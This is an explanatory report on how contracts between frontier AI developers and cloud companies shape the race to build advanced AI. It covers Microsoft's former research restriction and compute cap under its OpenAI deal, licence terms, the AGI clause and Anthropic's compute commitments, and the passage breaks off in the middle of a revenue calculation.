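# How Partnerships and Exclusivity Deals Between AI Developers and Cloud Companies Affect the Race to Superintelligence

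## Who builds frontier AI, and why developers need cloud companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training these models takes more computing power than most companies own, so some developers rent it from cloud companies. The cloud company often also invests in the developer and sells the developer's models to its own customers, which makes it the developer's cloud partner. The contracts between them cover prices and delivery dates, and some have also covered who may build advanced AI.

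Until October 2025, a contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, kept Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. Microsoft is one of the world's largest companies and runs a cloud business, Azure. In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, called the restriction "a big limitation" for a company of that scale. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with others. Nine days later, Suleyman announced a team to build superintelligence. The new agreement let a large competitor into the race, and researchers disagree about whether having more competitors makes a catastrophe from advanced AI more or less likely.

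AGI has no settled definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldman and Kahn define it more loosely, as a system as capable as an individual human at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that performs far better than humans at virtually all tasks. People often conflate the two terms. For example, Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) uses one phrase about equalling or surpassing human intelligence to cover both.

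Rivalry to be first can change how fast developers move and how much they spend on safety, an effect usually called race dynamics. In November 2025, Suleyman rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" in the blog post that introduced the new team, but said in the interview with Goldman and Kahn that he wanted developers to go as fast as possible, so long as the technology does no harm.

### What a developer needs, and what a cloud partner supplies

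A frontier developer needs compute, capital, customers and researchers. A cloud partner can supply all of these except the researchers.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Most of that compute goes into research rather than serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models and $2.4 billion on serving the models it already sold (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). On those figures, a company content with its present models could get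 by on about a fifth of the spending, so developers depend heavily on their suppliers because they want to stay at the frontier.

Cloud companies own the data centres and most of the chips that Claude runs on. To avoid relying on any one of them, Anthropic wrote software that divides its work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini notes that this took years of investment. A developer whose software runs on only one supplier's chips cannot leave that supplier quickly, even if its contract allows it to.

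Developers need capital because they commit to computing bills long before the revenue arrives. Kahn reports that Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing in the coming years, and that it owes much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Such a binding promise is called a compute commitment. Many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A cloud partner can help by investing in the developer or charging it less. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that Microsoft gave OpenAI discounts on computing in the early days and expected promotional advantages in return. Quartz reported the testimony, which came in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from its original nonprofit structure.

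Anthropic has now also raised about $91.6 billion in its public offering. It sold a further $26 billion of shares at the same price to seven chip and cloud companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Together, these sums would pay for only about a quarter of the cloud purchases it has promised.

Cloud companies also bring AI developers customers. Many businesses already have an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft and can buy Claude through it, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Such sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A cloud company that sells a developer's models may want to be the only one that does. Exclusivity is a contract term that reserves hosting, selling or licensing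 a developer's technology for one partner.

The business can also matter a good deal to the cloud company. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. In *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, Bishop (2026) takes the revenue figure from Microsoft's quarterly filing and notes that Xbox brought in less, as did search and advertising.

Developers also need researchers, who can't be rented along with the chips. Microsoft hired many of its own. Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, the new team's chief scientist, arrived in March 2024 through a deal with Inflection, a startup that Suleyman had co-founded. Others came from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft already had the data centres, money and customers when the restriction ended, but Suleyman still expected to need several years before the company was fully on the path to building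 its own frontier models. That suggests the contract was only one of the things holding Microsoft back.

A developer's suppliers may also be its rivals. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warns that they could put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's when capacity is short, and that they may learn things about its operations that help them compete. These warnings appear in the prospectus's risk factors, which list what might go wrong, and are not evidence that any of the three has done either.

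### Who is tied to whom in December 2026

Anthropic's ties are the best documented, because US law requires companies to disclose a great deal before they sell shares to the public. OpenAI has no public filing, so the names of its suppliers below are less certain. They come from a tally of signed contracts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the market-news tracker AIStockWire.

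| Developer | Main compute suppliers | Outside investors | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon | Microsoft (roughly 27% in October 2025), among others | GPT |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX; on a smaller scale Nscale and Lambda | Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%), Microsoft, Nvidia and other chip companies, public shareholders | Claude |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own data centres and TPU chips | None of its own; part of Google | Gemini |
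| Microsoft AI | Microsoft's own Azure cloud, plus outside capacity | None of its own; part of Microsoft | MAI |
| Meta | Its own data centres, plus outside capacity | Public shareholders | Muse |
| xAI | Data centres of its parent, SpaceX | None of its own; part of SpaceX | Grok |
| Amazon | Its own cloud, AWS, and its Trainium chips | Public shareholders | Nova |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon own their clouds. If Google DeepMind wants a larger training run, Google can decide internally. Meta and SpaceX also own data centres, though neither began as a cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power, so before they can grow they have to reach terms with another company, often one that sells a competing model. According to AIStockWire, the two account for about 89% of the value of the AI computing contracts it tracks. It counts contracts at face value, including amounts that are only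 upper limits, so the dollar totals probably overstate what the two will spend, but this is less likely to explain why their share is so large.

Microsoft and Meta own enormous data centres but still rent capacity from others. They come third and fourth on the same list of buyers, with about $71 billion and $65 billion in contracts. Anthropic, a renter, is moving the other way. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, outside partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing from them. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic expects this arrangement to provide a growing share of its compute, which would make it less dependent on its competitors, though it would still owe its suppliers just as much.

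SpaceX, an odd entry in the table, owns the developer of Grok because Musk folded xAI into it. Between May and October 2026, it also agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, using Nvidia processors that SpaceX owns. A company in the race can evidently still find it worthwhile to rent capacity to a competitor.

Microsoft now sells its own models alongside those of its partners. In November 2026, it released MAI-Code-2 for demanding programming work and a cheaper version for everyday coding. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) also describes a Microsoft model for routine decisions inside software, which the company built on Google's Gemma 4 model. A year after the restriction ended, Microsoft was developing its own models but still relied on those of other companies.

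Amazon and Google together held 28% of Anthropic at its listing, but their shares carry no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this non-voting stock as mainly "strategic business partners". A company that the co-founders organised has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a separate trust chooses the majority of the board. Any influence the cloud partners have over Anthropic therefore comes mostly from their contracts, which set how much computing they deliver, when, and on what conditions.

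Those contracts are only partly public. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its prospectus, many of them supplier agreements. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large parts blacked out, including chip prices and the revenue targets that unlock some of Google's money. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners and counted eighteen ties, only four of which both sides named. The prospectus does not mention Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Most of what outsiders know about the Microsoft–OpenAI contract comes from the companies' own summaries, court testimony and press reports.

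### The Microsoft–OpenAI agreements in order

The amounts for the first three entries come from Quartz's report on the Musk trial.

- 2019: Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.
- 2021: Microsoft invested another $2 billion.
- 2023: Microsoft invested another $10 billion.
- January 2025: OpenAI unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, and Microsoft lost its status as exclusive cloud provider, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom*.
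- October 2025: OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement that freed Microsoft to pursue AGI and ended its right of first refusal, meaning its right to take OpenAI's computing business on the offered terms before anyone else could.
- February 2026: OpenAI issued a statement that Simon Willison includes in a history of the contract's AGI terms.
- April 2026: OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud.

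### Four kinds of contract term

Four kinds of term in these contracts bear on who can build frontier AI and how fast.

- Research restrictions forbid or limit a partner's own work on frontier models. Microsoft accepted one in its contract with OpenAI.
- Licences let a partner use the developer's technology for a set time. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032, and earlier versions of the contract had an AGI clause, under which some of Microsoft's rights would change or end once AGI was reached.
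- Exclusive hosting and sale reserve a developer's models to one cloud, so that customers who want the models have to go there.
- Investment tied to compute purchases sends a supplier's money back to the supplier. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are a form of loan, and Anthropic can use them only to cover the rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom.

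## Contract terms that barred a partner from building its own AGI

The contract that barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own also set a compute cap, a limit on how much computing it could use to train any one model, according to Goldman and Kahn. A ban on AGI alone would have been hard to enforce because the usual definitions describe what a finished system can do, which nobody can test before the system is built. With a cap, both companies can check whether a planned model is within the limit before training starts.

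### What is confirmed and what is not

Executives have publicly confirmed the ban. In *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, a 2026 interview with the journalist Nilay Patel, Suleyman said the October 2025 contract had freed Microsoft to "pursue superintelligence independently". OpenAI also listed this freedom among the changes, which implies that Microsoft did not have it before.

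The cap is less certain. Goldman and Kahn name no source for it. Suleyman's remark about "a big limitation" comes right after their description of the cap, so he was probably talking about it. But he gave no figure, and neither company has published one.

The 2030 end date comes from anonymous sources. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* cites the Wall Street Journal, which attributed the date to people familiar with the matter. Business Insider's *OpenAI used to prevent Microsoft pursuing AGI* attributes it to one such person, who may also be one of the Journal's sources. The date is at least plausible, because The Decoder reports that the whole contract was due to expire in 2030.

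It is also unclear when the restriction began. The companies' 36-page contract from 2019 became public as an exhibit in the Musk trial. A short news item, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, quotes the contract's definition of AGI but does not mention a research restriction. The companies may have agreed to the restriction in 2019 or in a later round of investment.

Microsoft kept building models while the restriction applied. Axios reported that the company worked on smaller language models and on systems for images and voice. The Decoder traces one family of small models, Phi, to the failure of Arrakis, a cheaper model that OpenAI had been developing. Arrakis was supposed to save Microsoft money in products such as Bing.

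### How a compute cap works

Developers commonly estimate the computing in a training run with this formula:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

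Suppose, for illustration, that the cap were 10^25 FLOP. A developer that trains on 10 trillion tokens could then build a model with at most 10^25 / (6 × 10^13) parameters, or about 167 billion. With 30 trillion tokens, the limit would fall to about 56 billion. The developer could choose between a larger model and more data, as long as the total training compute stayed under the cap.

A model can have far more parameters than this calculation suggests. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, and only the active parameters count in the formula. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a model released in June 2026, describes an underlying model, MAI-Base-1, with 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active for any one token. Microsoft trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens.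 By the formula, that took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a model with almost a trillion parameters would fit under the illustrative cap.

Goldman and Kahn describe the cap in FLOPS, which they explain as calculations per second. The abbreviation causes a lot of confusion because people use it for both a computer's speed and the total number of operations in a job. A cap on training would have to limit the total, because under a cap on speed alone, a developer could run fewer chips for longer and end up with the same model.

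Microsoft's next large model, MAI-Base-2, shows the difference. Microsoft trained it on about 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days (Ehsan 2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's*). If each chip did 10^15 useful operations per second, a round number chosen for the example, the whole cluster would have run at 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second and performed about 5 × 10^25 operations in 38 days. Half the chips would have reached the same total in 76 days. Under a cap of 10^25 total operations, Microsoft would have had to stop the full cluster after about a week.

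### Why better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of operations, so a cap that stays the same allows more capable models every year. The MAI-Thinking-1 report contains a way to measure this. Its authors first train a series of small models with their existing method and fit a curve to the results:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

Here L is the model's error in predicting text and C is the compute used to train it. A and α are constants that describe how quickly the error falls as compute grows. E is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used. The paper then defines the efficiency gain as how many times as much compute the old method would need to match a new one. With an efficiency gain of 10, a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP gets a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP with the old method.

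These gains compound. If efficiency doubled every year, a cap that the companies set in 2023 and kept until 2030 would by then allow models that would have needed 128 times as much compute in 2023. The doubling is an assumption, and gains measured on small models may not hold for larger ones. The Microsoft team warns that a new technique often helps less as the compute budget grows, so it tests each change at several sizes.

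Some recent gains are much larger than a doubling. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the small AI company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese model with downloadable weights, using about 50 times less compute. The run took about half the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and cost about $0.5 million. A compute cap just low enough to rule out DeepSeek's training run would still have allowed Magic almost 50 times the compute it needed.

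People discussing limits on the whole industry have run into the same problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who thought this a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

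A compute cap also has to specify which stages of training count. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Microsoft ran this stage for thousands of steps on MAI-Thinking-1. If a contract counted only pre-training, a developer could use unlimited compute for post-training. Neither company has said which stages the Microsoft cap covered.

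### Why Microsoft accepted the restriction

Nadella explained in the Musk trial why Microsoft relied on OpenAI, though his testimony bears only indirectly on the restriction. According to GeekWire, he called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so its own AI teams had to go without the computing power given to OpenAI. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", he said, and Microsoft was taking "a massive dependency on OpenAI".

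If Microsoft couldn't afford a second supercomputer, it gave up little then by promising not to train the largest models. It also stood to gain a lot. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

OpenAI's reasons for the restriction are poorly documented, but a likely one is that Microsoft had a licence to its technology and ran the machines on which it trained, so without a restriction no company would have been better placed to build a rival model. Amazon and Google don't seem to have accepted anything similar when they invested in Anthropic, since both train large models of their own. But both were already building such models, and Anthropic could use each company's interest to bargain with the other. OpenAI could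 not do that in 2019, when, according to Nadella, nobody else was willing to fund it.

In an April 2022 email, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on a much smaller Microsoft for the operating system of its personal computers, and Microsoft later outgrew IBM. Nadella testified that he therefore wanted access to the intellectual property from the partnership, and wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge.

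Citing The Information, The Decoder reports that Suleyman had trouble reproducing OpenAI's models after he joined Microsoft. He complained for weeks, including to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations under the contract. OpenAI shared information selectively, so Microsoft's teams had difficulty understanding how it had taught its models to reason step by step. This account comes from unnamed sources and mostly reflects Microsoft's side.

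By then the restriction hurt Microsoft more. The two companies had been competing for the same business customers since March 2023, and Microsoft could increasingly afford large clusters, including a second supercomputer. It spent about $116 billion on capital projects in its 2026 financial year, according to Ehsan.

### What the October 2025 agreement changed

The new agreement lets Microsoft pursue AGI alone or "in partnership with third parties". Those could include OpenAI's competitors, such as Anthropic, in which Microsoft has since invested.

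A narrower limit on compute replaced the old one. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone declared that AGI had arrived, the resulting models would be "subject to compute thresholds". OpenAI gave no number, writing only that the thresholds were "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". That wording doesn't make clear whether the thresholds measure total operations or cluster size. OpenAI also didn't say whether Microsoft would have to stop at the threshold or could continue under other conditions.

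Microsoft can avoid the thresholds by not using OpenAI's technology, and so far it has built its main models that way. It trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, excluding text written by AI models as far as it could. It also avoided distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The reason given in the report is that imitated abilities are less robust and harder to steer. Microsoft did use OpenAI's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, but a dispute over something that minor seems unlikely.

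No published account seems to cover what happened to the thresholds when the companies amended the contract in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the amendment removed the AGI clause, so Microsoft's licence no longer depends on how far the technology advances. The thresholds were meant to apply until somebody declared AGI. If the contract no longer provides for such a declaration, the amendment may have removed the thresholds too, or they may still apply with no event to end them.

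### What Microsoft has built since

When Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025, he told Axios that it would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. By then, Microsoft AI had been working for about a year towards what Suleyman called self-sufficiency. According to the reference page *MAI-1*, it had trained an earlier language model of that name on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Suleyman told Patel that after October he assembled the new team and built clusters large enough to train frontier models.

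Ali Farhadi had taken over the team by August 2026. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that he too described self-sufficiency as the long-term mission.

Its first large result, MAI-Thinking-1, came in June 2026, about seven months after the new agreement. The model solved 52.8% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and 97% of the problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition. Microsoft called it competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized Anthropic model, and said that people preferred it in blind comparisons. Microsoft also said that it matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on coding. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) noted that these results still needed independent replication.

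Suleyman was fairly modest in Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*, saying that Microsoft had got there in six months and was "neck and neck" with what had been the state of the art a few months before. By his account, Microsoft was close behind the frontier in June, though he had more reason than anyone to rate its position generously.

On 15 October 2026, Microsoft announced that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. It called the model 4 to 12 times more compute-efficient than DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. The same day, Suleyman told employees that it was better than the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter as much compute to train. Ehsan points out that Microsoft published no benchmarks to support this.

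Microsoft was unusually well placed to make the comparison. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays Business Insider's account of the meeting in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). According to that account, Suleyman said Microsoft had confidentially tested the models against each other, and he suggested that it had special access to information about OpenAI's models. So Microsoft probably knows how much compute OpenAI used, but outsiders cannot check the figure. Suleyman was also speaking to his own staff about a supplier they were trying to replace.

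A better test followed in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers report how well their models predict text, and published OpenAI's own results. The measure he used, log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, a score of 0.819 corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%. Suleyman replied the same day with two Microsoft scores on OpenAI's test set. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, gives the numbers:

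| Model before post-training | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 |
| OpenAI's newest models | below 0.8 |
| OpenAI model behind recent mathematical breakthroughs | about 0.76 |

The scores are comparable because both companies used the same test set and tokenizer. Suleyman said they put MAI-Base-2 "in the same ballpark" as the model underneath GPT-5.6 Sol. That claim is weaker than what he had told employees a month earlier, but both can be true because the earlier one was based on Microsoft's private tests. GPT-5.6 was no longer OpenAI's best model by then, so Microsoft had roughly caught up with OpenAI's previous generation.

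Training a model to predict text is also only the first stage of building a useful system, and in October MAI-Base-2 was still in post-training. The language models Microsoft released on 17 November were more specialised. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) puts MAI-Code-2 at 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. These are Microsoft's own comparisons, and they cover only coding.

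Independent scores for Microsoft's general language models are hard to find. In October, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, so developers cannot easily train for them. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Google's best model scored 50 and the best Chinese model scored 46. Artificial Analysis named no Microsoft models among the leaders.

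The end of the restriction has therefore added a developer close to the frontier in about a year. Microsoft's pre-training is near the level of OpenAI's previous generation, but the company has not yet shown a general-purpose model that competes with the best ones. Suleyman's forecast of a year or two looks about right.

The restriction doesn't explain all of the earlier delay. The old contract might have allowed MAI-Base-1, whose 7 × 10^24 FLOP could have been below the undisclosed cap. MAI-Base-2 used several times as much compute and came from a team that Microsoft openly set up to pursue superintelligence. A ban on pursuing AGI would have made that project very hard to defend, whatever the cap was. If the ban's reported end date is correct, Microsoft would have had to wait until 2031 to start the project.

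## Licences to a developer's technology, and the clause tied to AGI

While the research restriction lasted, Microsoft got its most advanced AI through a licence to OpenAI's technology. A broad enough licence can also help the licensee build its own models. Under the original terms, Microsoft had no rights to anything OpenAI made after reaching AGI, so a great deal of money depended on the meaning of "AGI", which the two companies understood differently.

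### What Microsoft's licence covers

The October 2025 announcement contains the most detailed public description of the licence. In it, OpenAI distinguished its models and products from its research IP (intellectual property), which it defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Microsoft had rights to both, with different end dates.

| OpenAI's technology | Microsoft's rights under the October 2025 agreement |
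|---|---|
| Models and products, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, with "appropriate safety guardrails" after AGI |
| Model weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models | Retained; not research IP, so presumably also through 2032 |
| Data-centre hardware and software | Retained, presumably on the same terms |
| Confidential development methods | Through 2030, or until an expert panel verified AGI if that came first |
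| Models meant only for research or internal use | Same as for confidential methods |
| Consumer hardware | None |

A model's weights are the parameter values that training produces, and its architecture is the design of its network. With the weights, the architecture and the code for running a model, Microsoft can operate it without OpenAI's help. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. The confidential methods are the know-how behind the model, and presumably include how OpenAI chooses training data and designs tasks for reinforcement learning, though OpenAI did not give that much detail.

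It is hard to tell whether a model that OpenAI has trained but not released counts as research IP. Weights do not, yet OpenAI gave internal models as an example of research IP. Lockwood, who summarised the announcement in online notes, found the division unclear and asked whether Microsoft had kept both kinds of rights, which it probably had. For an internal model, the earlier end date must cover the weights too, or the example would mean very little. The classification matters because developers often use their best models internally before they sell them.

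According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site in California, Nadella testified in the Musk trial that Microsoft's older rights gave it OpenAI's "know-how" and an "exclusive" licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could still sell the technology itself, so "exclusive" seems to have meant that no third company could get a licence. Microsoft also won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, where they can learn things that nobody writes down. In future it may have one there for every ten OpenAI employees, which would mean 500 at a company of 5,000 people.

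In 2023, after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, Nadella told a magazine that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability". The American Bazaar reports that he told the court he had been trying to reassure customers, so the remark is poor evidence of what the contract allowed. *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's account of his more careful testimony that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company.

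### How a licensee can become a rival

A company that trains a frontier model from scratch has to find a design that works, gather the data and pay for many experiments that fail. A licensee with the weights can skip much of this. It can continue training the existing model, or use it to write and grade training material for a new one. But the weights are only for one model, which falls behind as better ones appear. A licensee that also knows the methods can try to train the next model itself.

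The October 2025 agreement set compute thresholds for Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to develop AGI, which implies that Microsoft could use it for that purpose if it stayed below those thresholds.

Microsoft came close to taking over OpenAI's work in the days after Altman's firing in November 2023. It set up a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. GeekWire found in court files that Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team would cost about $25 billion. With the staff, the licence and its own supercomputers, Microsoft could have continued much of OpenAI's work, although the ban on pursuing AGI might still have applied. OpenAI's board could fire Altman but could not stop the work from moving elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, testified that he changed his mind about the firing because he feared the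 instability would destroy the company.

The licence was less useful without OpenAI's staff. Suleyman's team had trouble reproducing OpenAI's reasoning models, and Microsoft has since trained its main models without OpenAI's technology. So Microsoft became a rival, but apparently not mainly by copying OpenAI.

### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2025

When the partnership began in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The announcement did not define AGI, but the trial exhibit later showed that the contract did. The contract's definition is almost identical to the one in OpenAI's charter, except that it refers to "a highly autonomous system" where the charter has the plural "systems". Many specialised systems that together did most human work might satisfy the charter, while the contract seems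 to require a single system that does all of that work. The difference may be accidental, but lawyers would have used it in a dispute over billions of dollars.

The Information reports that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided that the AI could outsmart humans. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this condition in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

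A later agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, made in 2023, added a financial test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report on the agreement, based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. There was a maximum because OpenAI's for-profit arm originally limited how much its investors could earn. Fortune (2019) put the limit for the first backers at 100 times their investment.

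That would have suited Microsoft, because OpenAI could not have cut off its access until OpenAI expected enough profit to pay the early investors in full. The threshold may also have been rising. According to a footnote in Brad Smith's 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, Microsoft's projected return would increase by 20% a year from 2025. If the investors' maximum profits grew at the same rate, a threshold of $100 billion would have reached about $207 billion after four years.

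Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that the test would keep the partnership in place "basically forever", because OpenAI had never made a profit and expected only about $4 billion in revenue in 2024. The article assumed, without access to the original report, that OpenAI had to earn the $100 billion, probably in a single year. Under the quoted wording, the systems only had to be capable of generating that much in total. OpenAI might have claimed that a new model met the test before selling any access to it, if its forecast was optimistic enough.

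Before the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft openly disagreed about the clause, which Microsoft wanted to remove. OODAloop, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, writes that Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it.

OpenAI could threaten to declare that it had achieved AGI, but Microsoft could hold up OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85% of outside partners' contributions to OpenAI's for-profit arm, which gave Microsoft an effective veto over major decisions, including mergers and changes to the company's structure. A Microsoft executive testified that this veto covered OpenAI's plan to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

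Under their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could restructure, and Microsoft gained rights to post-AGI models and uncapped returns. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it, so OpenAI could no longer make that decision alone, as TechRadar pointed out.

### What the companies announced in 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a large funding round that included Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, were unchanged. They did not give the definition. It could have been the charter's wording, the profit test or something else, so outsiders still didn't know what the panel would have to verify.

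The April 2026 amendment came two months later. Payments from OpenAI to Microsoft would now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was dead, adding "as far as I can tell", and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. The Decoder reported the end of the clause as a fact. In its announcement, however, OpenAI did not mention AGI at all. Comparing it with the October terms gives a more mixed picture:

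| Term that depended on AGI in October 2025 | What OpenAI announced in April 2026 | Does it still depend on AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032 | No |
| Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, through which other software uses its models | OpenAI may use any cloud | No |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap | No |
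| Microsoft's rights to research IP | Nothing | Unknown |
| Compute thresholds for Microsoft | Nothing | Unknown |
| Expert panel | Nothing | Unknown |

The companies have removed AGI from the terms that involved the most money, but Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods and internal models could still end early if a panel verified AGI.

People also disagree about why Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence. In return, Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. The Information, as cited by The Decoder, reported that OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon's cloud forced the negotiation, so Microsoft may simply have preferred a deal to a dispute. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* therefore overstates its case when it argues that the change makes sense only if Microsoft no longer needed exclusivity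 because it had its own models.

### What a declaration was worth

Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary from before the April amendment, estimated that OpenAI sent Microsoft about 20% of its revenue and would essentially stop doing so once it reached AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had revenue of $20 billion a year. Then

annual saving = revenue share × revenue = 0.20 × $20 billion = $4 billion

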